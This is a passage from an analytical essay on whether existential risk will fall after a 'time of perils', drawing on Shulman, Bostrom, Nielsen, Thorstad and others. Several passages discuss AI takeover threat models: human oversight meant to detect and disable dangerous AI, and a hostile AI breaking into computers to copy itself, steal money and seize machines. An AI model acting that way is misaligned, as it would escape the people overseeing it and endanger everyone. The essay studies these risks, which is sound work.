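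MacAskill and Assadi suggest that major treaties should include clauses requiring countries to renew the treaties. Each renewal is a chance for the protection to lapse, so such clauses make most sense while people are still learning what they want to preserve. Another way to limit the damage from bad values is to make only a few rules permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could kill everyone. Even that ban would need enforcers able to overpower any army that broke it, and anyone who could change the enforcers' instructions could use the enforcers to impose much more than the ban.

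## Risk falls because AI strengthens defence against attack

An agreement that has to last for millions of years needs enforcers that nobody can resist. Humanity could do without such enforcers if civilisation became so hard to destroy that any attempt would fail. Power could then stay spread among many governments, companies and people, even if some of them were hostile to one another.

Four of the seven reasons Shulman gives for expecting risk to fall, as quoted on the EA Forum, describe a world better able to withstand disasters. Wealth and technology would make people immune to natural disasters. Cheap detection, physical barriers and sterilisation would stop pathogens. Countries that stayed out of a nuclear war would survive the nuclear winter after it. Industry would depend on small local supply chains that could regrow after a disaster.

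Nuclear winter threatens neutral countries because soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. A country with abundant energy could grow food under lamps or make it in factories. Local production would help after almost any disaster, because most factories today depend on parts from many countries and a broken supply chain can stop them even if they are undamaged. Shulman expects industry to become more like information goods, such as software, which cost almost nothing to copy. If a single town could make most of what it needed from stored designs and local materials, its survivors could start to rebuild without waiting for outside help.

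AI would strengthen defence mainly by making it affordable. It could make societies far richer and take over much of the research, manufacturing and monitoring. Shulman also expects aligned AI to block attacks by unaligned AI.

On Ord's estimates, engineered pandemics, nuclear war and natural disasters carry a combined risk of about 3.4% this century, nearly all of it from pandemics. Perfect protection against all three would still leave the risk from AI, and roughly another 5% from unforeseen dangers and other human-made ones such as nanotechnology. At a steady risk of 5% per century, humanity would survive about twenty centuries on average. So the defences would also have to work against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

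### Keeping pathogens out

Shulman's most detailed case concerns biological threats. Shulman (2020) argues that detection and barriers could end the danger from new pathogens, natural or engineered. Sequencing machines read the genetic material in a sample, so they can reveal a pathogen no doctor has seen before. Their cost has fallen enormously, and Shulman thinks that many countries will probably be able to afford constant monitoring by 2050 and that even individual homes could eventually have it. Infected people could then isolate before they passed the disease on. In the Italian town of Vò, universal testing for Covid found 3% of people infected. Ten days later the figure was 0.3%, and it then fell to zero.

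If detection failed, people could live behind barriers. The most secure laboratories filter their air and sterilise whatever passes in or out. Shulman found that these laboratories cost $700 to $1,200 per square foot to build, compared with nearly $1,000 per square foot for the median home in San Francisco. He guessed that some rich countries could house their people to a similar standard with existing technology, given years of warning and an effort on the scale of the Second World War. Robots would make this easier by doing the jobs that require going outside.

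These measures work even if nobody knows which pathogen is coming. A good enough filter removes a virus whatever its genes are, and research on filters gives an attacker little help. *The four pillars*, an online essay on biodefence, recommends general defences because a creative attacker has too many options for defenders to prepare for each. Its four pillars are protective equipment, barriers and sterilisation, early-warning systems, and medical countermeasures that developers can produce quickly once an outbreak begins.

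Preventing extinction is also easier than preventing mass death. A few thousand people in sealed buildings could be enough for humanity to survive, provided they could feed themselves and come out safely later.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the defences will be built in time. Shulman doubts that countries would rebuild their homes because of a speculative threat, and expects only a limited number of protected facilities before a catastrophe unless societies become much richer or the danger becomes much plainer. Worsening outbreaks would probably prompt countries to spend more, but a pathogen that spread without symptoms would give no such warning, and people might carry it into the shelters. RAND (2025) studied whether the United States could protect itself against three severe biological scenarios, including a lethal disease that spreads too fast for countermeasures and a silent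 threat that is hard to detect. RAND considers all three a challenge to the country's existing defences.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Thorstad asks why more technology should make people safer when pessimists blame technology for the present danger. Shulman can answer that some technologies favour defenders and may eventually outweigh those that favour attackers, but this outcome is not guaranteed.

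In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the world's glass, and they could not have kept the method secret for long because physicists elsewhere would have discovered it. People seeking revenge or ransom, or just curious to see what would happen, would have destroyed many cities. Bostrom thinks humanity was lucky that a bomb actually needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make.

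His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines this condition by three features. Police cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns. States have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict. People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

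Bostrom describes four ways in which this could happen.

| What makes the world vulnerable | Bostrom's example | Would stronger defences help? |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Easy nuclear bombs | Yes, if they stop nearly every attack |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to use destructive weapons | Nuclear arsenals that a surprise attack could wipe out | Yes, if arsenals can survive the attack |
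| A great many people each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Only indirectly, since nobody is attacking |
| A technology has a hidden flaw that causes a disaster | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | Hardly at all |

The last kind is more realistic than its example suggests. In 1954, American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb test to yield 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would contribute nothing, added to the explosion.

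For the first kind, the risk depends heavily on how many people are able to attack. Suppose each person who can build a doomsday weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. If a thousand people can build one, the chance that somebody uses it is about 10% per century. If a million people can, there will be about one attack a year, and the defences would have to stop all but one attack in a million to bring the risk down to 0.01% per century.

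Bostrom leaves open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if true, it would not refute the time of perils hypothesis. He counts either the death of 15% of the world's population or a halving of global output for more than a decade as devastation, and humanity could recover from either. He mentions a stricter version about existential catastrophe but does not use it. He also says that a vulnerability can close when people find an affordable protection, which Shulman expects to happen. Without such a protection, the world stays vulnerable for as long as it has the technology.

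Bostrom's general remedy is constant worldwide surveillance together with effective global governance, which would come close to a singleton. He also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order so that nobody else needs a machine for it. That could reduce the danger from engineered pathogens, but it conflicts with Shulman's hope for local production, because a town that can make everything it needs to recover from a disaster can probably also make dangerous things.

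### Dangerous discoveries from aligned AI

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would make the world more vulnerable even if its makers aligned it. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he gives reasons to expect ASI to find a "recipe for ruin", his term for a cheap and easy technology that could end humanity.

People want AI to understand nature as deeply as possible because that understanding leads to medicines, materials and much else, but it can also lead to weapons. Quantum mechanics helped produce both modern electronics and the atomic bomb, and Nielsen doubts that humanity could have had one without the other. Superintelligence would make such discoveries much faster. An aligned system might refuse to help a terrorist, but the ideas behind it would spread, and someone else would build a version that did not refuse. Armies and people who believe that nobody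 should censor the truth would want such a version.

Safeguards on present systems are easy to remove. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the example of Evo 2, an AI model trained on the genomes of about 128,000 organisms. Its developers left out every virus that infects humans, other animals or plants, so the model is very poor at designing human viruses. But they released the model and its training code publicly. They acknowledged that further training might undo the precaution, and Nielsen thinks it almost certainly would.

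Faster discovery would be less dangerous if defence sped up equally. Nielsen expects it to lag, because defending against a new threat often takes a response from the whole of society, which can act only as fast as its institutions. He compares this with fire. Societies rely on building codes, better materials, alarms and fire brigades rather than trying to make matches that can't burn down a house, and by 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. The comparison is encouraging because it shows that people can live with a dangerous technology that anyone can use, but those defences took a long time and many fires to build.

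The order of inventions matters too. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that a missile shield has a very different effect if it arrives before long-range missiles than if it arrives after them. He most fears what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what else people had invented, so the only protection would be never to discover them.

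Nielsen states the best reply to his own argument, which is that humanity has usually allowed innovation and dealt with problems as they arose, and would have superintelligence to help. For example, an international treaty stopped most of the damage to the ozone layer, and violence between people has declined over the past four centuries even though technology has given each person more power to do harm. Nielsen accepts that this approach may keep working for a while, but he doubts that institutions could keep up if new dangers arrived ten or a hundred times as fast.

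Nielsen considers it very likely that superintelligence would find recipes for ruin, but he admits that this is an intuition people with different training often don't share. It is also hard to test, because any recipe that people can already describe didn't take superintelligence to find. He also uses "existential risk" to include disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people but that humanity would survive. His argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that aligned AI would be enough to make the world safe, but it doesn't show that defence will lose.

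It counts more strongly against the idea that developers have to solve alignment only once. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote that they would have to succeed "for all ASI systems, ever". In 2026 he made the broader claim that civilisation has to produce, "over and over again", enough safety to survive its own discoveries.

### Four layers of safety

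Not every safeguard against AI has to succeed repeatedly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four ways in which humanity might survive AI:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals give it no reason to destroy humanity.
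- **Oversight:** powerful AI with dangerous goals exists, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

The three philosophers treat these as layers of protection, any one of which would be enough. They calculate the risk of destruction by multiplying the four layers' chances of failure, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. If each layer has a 50% chance of working, the risk is 6.25%. At 90% the risk is one in 10,000, and at 10% it is about 66%. These figures cover a few thousand years, and destruction here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices.

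Unlike a technical plateau, which would be permanent, a ban would have to hold every year against every government and company able to break it. Cappelen and colleagues think a serious accident might persuade the world to impose a ban, as the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But they note that no such accident has ever held back a technology for a thousand years.

Alignment and oversight must work again for each new system that is powerful enough to destroy humanity. A 50% chance that alignment works therefore has to mean a 50% chance that it works for every such system over thousands of years. If there were 200 of them with independent risks, each would need about a 99.65% chance of being safe to give that overall 50%.

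Cappelen and colleagues doubt that people can keep AI safe indefinitely. Most safety measures depend on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or an off switch, and small risks accumulate. Better AI may help to make AI safer, but they expect danger and safety to grow unevenly, so that new abilities sometimes appear before anyone can control them. Success also leads to further risk, because developers will go on making AI systems more powerful as long as the systems prove safe.

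The risks from later systems may not be independent, however, if an aligned AI already in place can test those systems and help contain them. This help would be least useful when a new system was much more capable than the ones supervising it.

### The same risk, generation after generation

Suppose that each new generation of AI brings a 0.5% risk of existential catastrophe. Humanity's chance of surviving 200 generations is then about 37% (0.995^200 ≈ 0.37). If the risk instead starts at 0.5% and halves with each generation, the total risk stays below 1%, however many generations follow.

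| Change in risk from one generation to the next | Chance of surviving 200 generations | Chance of surviving all later generations too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| Falls by 1% | 65% | 61% |
| Falls by 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Halves | 99% | 99% |

Humanity has a better than even chance of surviving for ever even if risk falls by just 1% per generation, from 0.5% to 0.495% and so on. But the reductions must never stop, and nothing may push the risk back up.

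The uneven progress that Cappelen and colleagues expect would break that condition. Suppose the risk halves with each generation, but every twentieth generation brings a new ability that returns it to 0.5%. Each cycle of twenty then carries a total risk of about 1%. Humanity would have a 90% chance of surviving 200 generations, but it would not survive indefinitely. With one generation a year, the risk would be about 5% per century. Cutting a 20% risk this century by a tenth would then be worth only 0.4v.

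Two generations a year would be closer to the present pace of releases. A constant 0.5% risk from each generation would then compound to a 63% risk per century, far above even the pessimists' figure. Most AI systems so far have posed no existential risk, so these numbers can only apply to systems much more powerful than today's.

Whether the risk falls depends on the lasting effects of each generation of AI. A repaired program or a sealed building still protects people when the next generation arrives. But a dangerous discovery also remains available to attackers, and the next generation may make it easier to use.

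### Attack and defence in 2026

Attackers and defenders in computer security already use AI heavily. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its new model Claude Mythos Preview from general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had anything comparable. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI concluded from the public evidence that the model's ability to exploit flaws was about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear.

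This head start lasted ten weeks at most. Until June 9, the selected organisations were the only outside users of a model of this class. That day, as Anthropic announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, it released one to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

Even a brief lead can help defenders if they use it to examine a product before anyone depends on it. New Zealand's cyber security agency, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, suggests using AI to check and strengthen code before deploying it. HAWK illustrates the benefit of finding flaws early. It was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist attack by quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher,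 had found an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. Nobody had deployed it, so the attack harmed no users. If banks and governments had already adopted HAWK, they would have had to replace it while attackers tried to exploit the flaw.

Defenders are also repairing older software faster. On November 3, Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in the previous month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting such flaws.

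Three weeks later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its post of November 24, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, attributes the rise to automated hacking tools combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. AI made attackers faster and more persistent, and lowered their costs. But the agency found that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its statement that the tools "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". By December the NCSC had published another post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*.

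So the attacks succeeded mostly because organisations had not applied existing defences. A 2026 commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that automated tools for finding flaws are often most disruptive before defenders have adjusted to them. That period would be a small-scale time of perils. But organisations would have to get through another whenever a new model changed what attackers could do, and the autumn's victims had not adjusted even to well-known weaknesses.

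Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They therefore want to reform institutions without assuming that superintelligence will remake society.

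The NCSC's findings support the case for resilience, since better security habits would have prevented much of the harm. Resilience also helps whether a disaster comes from AI, a criminal or an accident. But slow institutions delay defences as well as harms. Nielsen and Kapoor et al. agree on this more than their conclusions suggest. If attackers can adopt a new tool in a week and hospitals take three years to do the same, slow change across society doesn't protect anyone during that gap.

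There is much less evidence on biological defence. In February 2026, Nielsen mentioned two ideas that he called rather speculative. People might wear devices that detect nearby threats and adjust their immune systems in response, and societies might secure all their buildings against pathogens. Neither idea is close to producing results that anyone could compare with an attacker's, as the NCSC can for software.

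### From computers to extinction

Software is unusually easy to repair. A company can fix a flaw once and send the repair to millions of machines within days. Protecting buildings against pathogens means installing equipment in each one, and there is no equivalent way to repair the human body. Success in computer security may therefore make defence against an engineered pandemic look easier than it would be.

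People also learn from failed defences only if they survive them. A reader of Thorstad's original forum post objected that engineers routinely make failure thousands of times less likely, and that civilisation ought to be harder to break than an aeroplane. Air travel has indeed become about fifty times safer per passenger in the past fifty years, according to Nielsen. He credits the market, because a crash is immediately visible and ruinously expensive for the company responsible. People could learn similar lessons about existential risks, but only from smaller disasters.

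Attackers' aims differ as well. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to make hostile groups faster and more efficient but not to change their goals. Most criminals want money, and they need their victims alive to pay it. A tenfold increase in their attacks would therefore be weak evidence that more people were trying to destroy humanity. There are exceptions, such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin gas in the 1990s and tried to bring about the end of the world. Its attacks killed dozens of people. Nielsen fears that AI would give such groups the competence they have usually lacked.

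Judging extinction risk by computer security could also make the danger look worse than it is. Attackers can try thousands of companies with little effort and need only a few to be careless, whereas someone who wanted to cause extinction would have to reach every person on Earth, including those on remote islands and in sealed shelters. Companies could suffer a thousand break-ins a day without any threat to human survival, but they could also prevent nearly all break-ins and still leave open the one route that could lead to extinction.

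The evidence applies best to hostile AI. Such a system would probably have to break into computers to copy itself, steal money or take control of machines, and the people overseeing it would depend on secure computers to detect and disable it. It could exploit any familiar weaknesses that hospitals and power companies leave open to criminals.

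## How probable the hypothesis must be and how probable it is

None of the six ways risk might fall is certain to work, and some look unlikely. But a defender of the astronomical value thesis may not need certainty, because even a small chance of success could make reducing risk very valuable if success would make the future long enough.

### A small chance of lasting safety

Suppose risk is 20% this century and an action cuts it by a tenth. With probability p, risk then drops to one in a million per century and stays there, which makes the action worth 20,000v. Otherwise risk stays at 20% forever, and the action is worth 0.1v, as on Thorstad's Simple Model. The action's expected value is the average of these two figures, weighted by their probabilities.

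| Probability of lasting safety (p) | Expected value of the action |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000v |
| 10% | 2,000v |
| 1% | 200v |
| 0.1% | 20v |
| 0.01% | 2.1v |
| 0.001% | 0.3v |
| 0.0001% | 0.12v |

A 1% chance of safety makes the action 2,000 times as valuable as it would be if the danger never ended. If the chance is below about one in 200,000, the possibility of safety adds less than the 0.1v the action is worth without it.

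Thorstad once told a reader that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing risk astronomically valuable. He conceded too much if every century is equally valuable, as the last row shows. He would be right if later centuries were also millions of times more valuable than this one.

The result depends heavily on which version of the hypothesis has the 1% chance. If the danger lasted five centuries and risk then fell to 0.01%, success would be worth 82v instead of 20,000v, and a 1% chance of it would add only 0.8v.

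Shulman defends the importance of small chances with a result from the climate economist Martin Weitzman. Economists usually reduce the value of a future benefit by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of delay. Suppose the right rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7%. A benefit of $1 million in 200 years is worth about $137,000 today at the low rate and $1.33 at the high one, for an average of about $68,000. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give only about $390. Almost all of the $68,000 comes from the chance that the low rate is right.

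Existential risk shrinks the future in the same way. Suppose the risk in each century after this one is equally likely to be 20% or one in a million. Humanity then has about a 50% chance of surviving another hundred centuries, almost entirely because the risk might be one in a million. At a steady 10%, roughly the average of the two risks, the chance would be about one in 38,000. Doubt about whether humanity will become safe therefore reduces the expected future by a fixed share, here half, however many centuries pass. Shulman concludes that Thorstad's argument works only for someone who is far more than 99% sure that humanity will never reach a safe and stable state.

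In *Extinction risk and longtermism*, Rendall applies similar reasoning to smaller risks. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1% a year, which leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. If the risk is a tenth of Stern's figure, the chance of surviving that long is 37%. Someone who finds the two estimates equally credible should put the chance at about 18%. That is the chance implied by a constant risk of 0.017% a year, which is much closer to Ng's estimate than to Stern's.

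### Survival as evidence

The Simple Model assumes that every century carries the same risk, independent of the others. A reader of Thorstad's original forum post objected that nobody knows how high that risk is, and that survival is evidence about it. The reader compared humanity to a sports team that forecasters expect to win 30% of its games. If the team wins more than half of them, it was probably better than the forecasters thought, rather than just very lucky.

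Suppose the risk per century is constant and equally likely to be 20% or 0.1%. The expected risk in the first century is then about 10%. A civilisation has an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries at the higher risk and a 99% chance at the lower. People still alive after ten centuries should therefore put the probability that they face the higher risk at only about 10%, which makes their expected risk for the next century about 2%. After twenty centuries, the expected risk is about 0.3%.

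In this example the danger never changes, and people only learn which kind of world they live in. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.1v in either world, so it is worth 0.1v overall, however long the average future is.

Another participant in the same discussion warned that this is easy to get wrong. Suppose there is an even chance that the risk per century is 20% for ever or one in a million for ever. The average risk this century is then 10%, and cutting it by a tenth lowers it by one percentage point. Surviving the century is worth 5v in the dangerous world and a million v in the safe one, or about 500,000v on average. Multiplying the two averages gives the action a value of 5,000v. Its true value is still 0.1v, because it removes a significant amount of risk only in the dangerous world, where surviving the century is worth just 5v.

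So the action is worth a great deal only if the world is dangerous now and will be safe later. Shulman's argument meets this condition because he expects new technology to make a dangerous world safe. General uncertainty about the level of danger is not enough to meet it.

The action also has to get humanity through the danger, not just delay it. Mathers (2025), in *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, asked whether leading longtermists, who give very high priority to improving the far future, had ever answered Thorstad. In the discussion that followed, Vasco Grilo said the easiest way to lower the risk of extinction in 2025 is to postpone it to 2026. He knew of no model showing how a lower risk in the near term translates into a better chance of lasting safety. Thorstad's formula leaves out this problem because it counts in whole centuries.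 A project that halved the risk this decade but left the same danger in the next would be worth very little.

### Three mistakes and a reply

Thorstad also thinks that longtermists exaggerate how much is at stake. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) begins with a calculation by Bostrom. If a billion people at a time lived on Earth for the next billion years, there would be 10^16 future lives. Bostrom inferred that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives.

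Thorstad objects that this treats the danger over the whole billion years as a single risk that people today can reduce. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the risk must average less than about two in a million per century. A change that sounds trivial may therefore require risk to fall to about a hundred-thousandth of the level pessimists assume, and to stay that low through later centuries, which nobody alive today can control.

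The next mistake is to ignore other dangers. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%, assuming that 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. In their most favourable case, the programme buys a year of life for 12.5 cents. When Thorstad adds a total risk of 20% per century, the price rises to $50. If the programme lowers biological risk only in this century, the price rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for roughly $100.

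Thorstad discusses the time of perils only briefly in this paper, but the hypothesis would undo both corrections. On his figures, if total risk fell to one in a million after this century, the price would return to about 13 cents. Even a 1% chance of such a fall would bring it down to about $12. The programme would be more cost-effective than the health charities if that chance were above roughly one in 1,300.

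The hypothesis does not help with the third mistake, which is to assume that the population will be about as large as resources allow. Women now have about 2.3 children on average, down from more than five in 1965, and in most rich countries they have too few to replace the population. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will be born, even without a catastrophe. If 30 billion future people each lived for a century in a perfectly safe world, the biosecurity programme would cost more than $400 per year of life.

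How low the risk must be depends on how fast the population grows, even if humanity settles the stars. In a model by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, people spread outwards at a tenth of the speed of light, and preventing extinction does more good than ordinary charity if risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new world before moving on, which lowers the threshold to about 0.15%.

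In the discussion that Mathers began, Ryan Greenblatt doubts that low fertility will last, because groups that have more children will make up a growing share of the population. He also says that many people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and few oppose it. Thorstad's paper had already answered the first point by noting that birth rates are falling even in the groups where they are highest, and that children often do not share their parents' wish for a large family. Thorstad largely agrees with Greenblatt about digital minds, since designers could make them want to multiply. It is also bold to forecast that the birth rate will stay at 1.66 for thousands of years, so Thorstad's third correction is a strong objection to anyone who assumes a full universe but a weak prediction.

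Bentham's Bulldog replied in December 2025 with *Three Mistakes in “Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk”*, also published as *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*. The blogger allows a 10% chance that near-zero risk is possible, and a 10% chance that nothing else destroys humanity first. Together these make preventing a catastrophe a hundred times less valuable. A 1% chance that people will try to fill the universe reduces the value by another factor of a hundred. But Bostrom has estimated that the future could hold 10^52 happy people, and dividing that by 10,000 still leaves an enormous number, 10^48.

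This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks Thorstad's corrections settle the matter, but Bentham's Bulldog chooses these probabilities without arguing for them.

Two months earlier, Chappell (2025) had made the general point in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. A single credible model with enormous stakes makes the expected stakes enormous, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right, unless an equally credible model has stakes just as large in the opposite direction. Thorstad had described the time of perils hypothesis as "probably false" and the arguments for it as "inconclusive". Chappell is right that neither description is enough to rule out enormous stakes. A hypothesis with a 10% chance of being true is probably false, yet in the table above that probability makes the action worth 2,000v.

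### Running out of zeros

In *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, Thorstad (2025) replies to both critics, accusing them of giving a strong claim a probability such as 1% without offering new evidence for it. As an example of a claim that nobody should give a 1% chance, he invents the "time of carols", a future in which someone ties everybody up and makes them listen to Christmas carols for ever. Countless stories about the far future are incompatible with one another, so most of them must have extremely low probabilities. Thorstad thinks a story needs a good argument to deserve a higher one.

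Chappell replied that the 1% was an illustration of how expected value works, and that the time of perils is far more credible than the time of carols. One good reason to think so is that people want to survive, so many will try to reduce risk in this century and later ones, whereas nobody is working towards compulsory carols. But they may not succeed, and Thorstad could fairly ask how much the wish to survive raises the probability that they will.

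He also told the podcast *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* that longtermists answer each objection by saying their case can survive it, but never ask whether it can survive all of them together. His forthcoming book starts from their claim that the best ways of helping the far future are perhaps 10^15 times as good as the best ways of helping people now. Each doubt then reduces that factor. Reducing it by eight orders of magnitude for doubts about population and nine for doubts about the time of perils makes a total of seventeen, which is more than the original fifteen.

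Modest doubts can together greatly reduce an action's expected value. The action considered here is worth 20,000v if safety comes after this century. If there is a 1% chance that it does, a 10% chance that the future is as good as longtermists hope, and a 10% chance that morality gives distant people full weight, the expected value from lasting safety is 2v. That is a large benefit, but few would call it astronomical, and achieving it requires removing a tenth of all the existential risk in the world.

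However, multiplying these probabilities is correct only if they are independent. Suppose there is a 1% chance that AI becomes capable enough to make the world safe, and that the same AI would also make a vast population possible. The chance of getting both is then close to 1%, not one in 10,000. People who rely on AI can often make this reply, because they expect one development to bring safety, wealth and settlement of space. Doubts large enough to remove eight or nine zeros also need an argument, because they amount to near certainty that the other side is wrong.

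### Is lasting danger more likely?

Thorstad thinks the hypothesis starts from a very low probability. It requires existential risk to stay low for a long time, shoot up, fall almost to nothing and then remain there forever, which is an unusual path for any quantity to follow. He wrote in 2022 that without a specific reason to expect the fall, people should give the hypothesis less than one chance in a million, and perhaps less than one in a billion.

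One of his readers replied that the alternatives are surprising too. Humanity has survived for a long time, so risk cannot always have been high. If it is high now, it must have risen, and it will either stay high or fall, but both possibilities involve the same surprising rise. The reader saw no reason to think permanent danger much more likely than a fall in risk, and thought that anyone who gave the time of perils hypothesis a probability below 10% needed positive arguments for permanent danger.

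This is a good answer to part of Thorstad's case. He lists the high risk of the present century among the claims that make the hypothesis improbable, but he grants that claim to the pessimists he is arguing with, so he cannot also count it against them.

Another participant replied that risk could follow many other paths. It might swing up and down, wander at random, keep climbing, or jump on rare occasions and stay at each new level. On most of these paths, the average risk over a long period is high. Even if risk does fall, the astronomical value thesis requires the fall to be early, deep and permanent, which is only one of many possibilities. The first reader then admitted to having forgotten about swings, and allowed that such reasoning might justify being 90% to 99.9% confident that the hypothesis is false, but not the many further nines that Thorstad wanted. In the table above, those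 confidence levels correspond to values from 2,000v down to 20v.

The same reader compared humanity's risk with risks to individual lives. People who survive an infection or a gunshot usually return to roughly their normal risk of death, and hardly anyone repeatedly faces a one-in-four chance of dying. But survivors rarely end up much safer than they were before. By this comparison, humanity might return to its old natural risk of about one in 10,000 per century. If that happened after this century, the action would be worth 200v, a hundredth of its value at one in a million. The comparison is also too optimistic in one respect, because a patient who recovers no longer has the infection, while humanity will still know how to make its weapons.

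A reader of *Rule high stakes in, not out* objected that giving lasting safety a fair chance also sounds overconfident, because it means believing that the risk in some distant century could be almost zero. The reader later withdrew the objection, because people who have survived N centuries have good evidence that the risk per century is no more than about 1/N. If risk falls in proportion to 1/N, the expected value of the future is infinite.

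The withdrawal was too hasty, because this sum grows extremely slowly. Suppose the risk is one in five this century, one in six the next, one in seven the century after, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth only about 1.2v over the next million centuries. If the risk instead falls from one in five to one in seven, then one in nine, and so on, the same cut is worth about 66v. A small difference in how fast risk falls therefore changes the answer more than fiftyfold, and general reasoning about the shapes of curves can't settle which rate is right. Most of the present danger comes from technology, so any estimate of the hypothesis's probability has to rest mainly on what technology is likely to do.

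### Eighteen premises

People who have thought about the technology still disagree widely. Shulman thinks humanity is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state if it survives the next few centuries. Rethink Priorities thinks a low credence in the AI version of the case is reasonable, and suggests that anyone who relies on that version must be comfortable acting on a probability below 1%.

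Rethink Priorities reaches this view by listing eighteen premises that the case may need. They fall into four groups: risk is high now, aligned AI will greatly reduce it, the future will be large and good, and that future deserves full moral weight. If all eighteen were necessary and independent, and each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all were true would be 15%. At 80% each, it would be 1.8%, and if the premises averaged less than about 77%, it would be below 1%.

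Rethink Priorities does not do this multiplication. It gives no probabilities for the premises, which it calls placeholders, and says that people could reasonably deny that some of them are necessary.

Several of the premises are clearly not necessary for the time of perils hypothesis. Six concern how good the future will be or how to value it, such as the premises that animals will not suffer too much and that digital minds matter. These bear on the astronomical value thesis, but risk could fall whether or not they are true. Another premise, that some power-seeking AI systems will permanently disempower all of humanity, describes the catastrophe itself. The hypothesis requires only a serious chance of this, which is already part of the present risk r, and the premise will prove false if humanity comes through safely. The premise that aligned AI is much harder to build than misaligned AI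 both supports and undermines the hypothesis. If it is false, the present danger is smaller, but safety is easier to reach.

Seven premises bear directly on whether AI would end the danger for people who survived it:

- building advanced AI is possible and affordable;
- aligned AI can solve the other existential risks;
- it can stop misaligned AI;
- it stays aligned indefinitely;
- no malicious person or group ever controls it;
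- no unknown danger defeats it;
- humanity does not meet hostile aliens.

At 80% each, there is a 21% chance that all seven are true, if they are independent. At 50% each, the chance is 0.8%.

The premises are probably not independent. An AI that could solve every other existential risk would also be good at stopping hostile AI and at noticing unfamiliar dangers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable, and that each premise is 95% likely if it does and 65% likely if it doesn't. Each premise is still 80% likely on average, but the chance that all seven are true rises from 21% to 37%. Some premises can also make others less likely. Rethink Priorities notes that developers may have to make AI less capable to keep it aligned, which would leave it less able to deal with other risks.

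The eighteen premises also describe only one way of becoming safe. If AI doesn't make humanity safe, we might still spread to other stars or find institutions that keep risk low. The time of perils hypothesis is therefore more probable than its AI version, though probably not by much, because the other routes look weak without AI.

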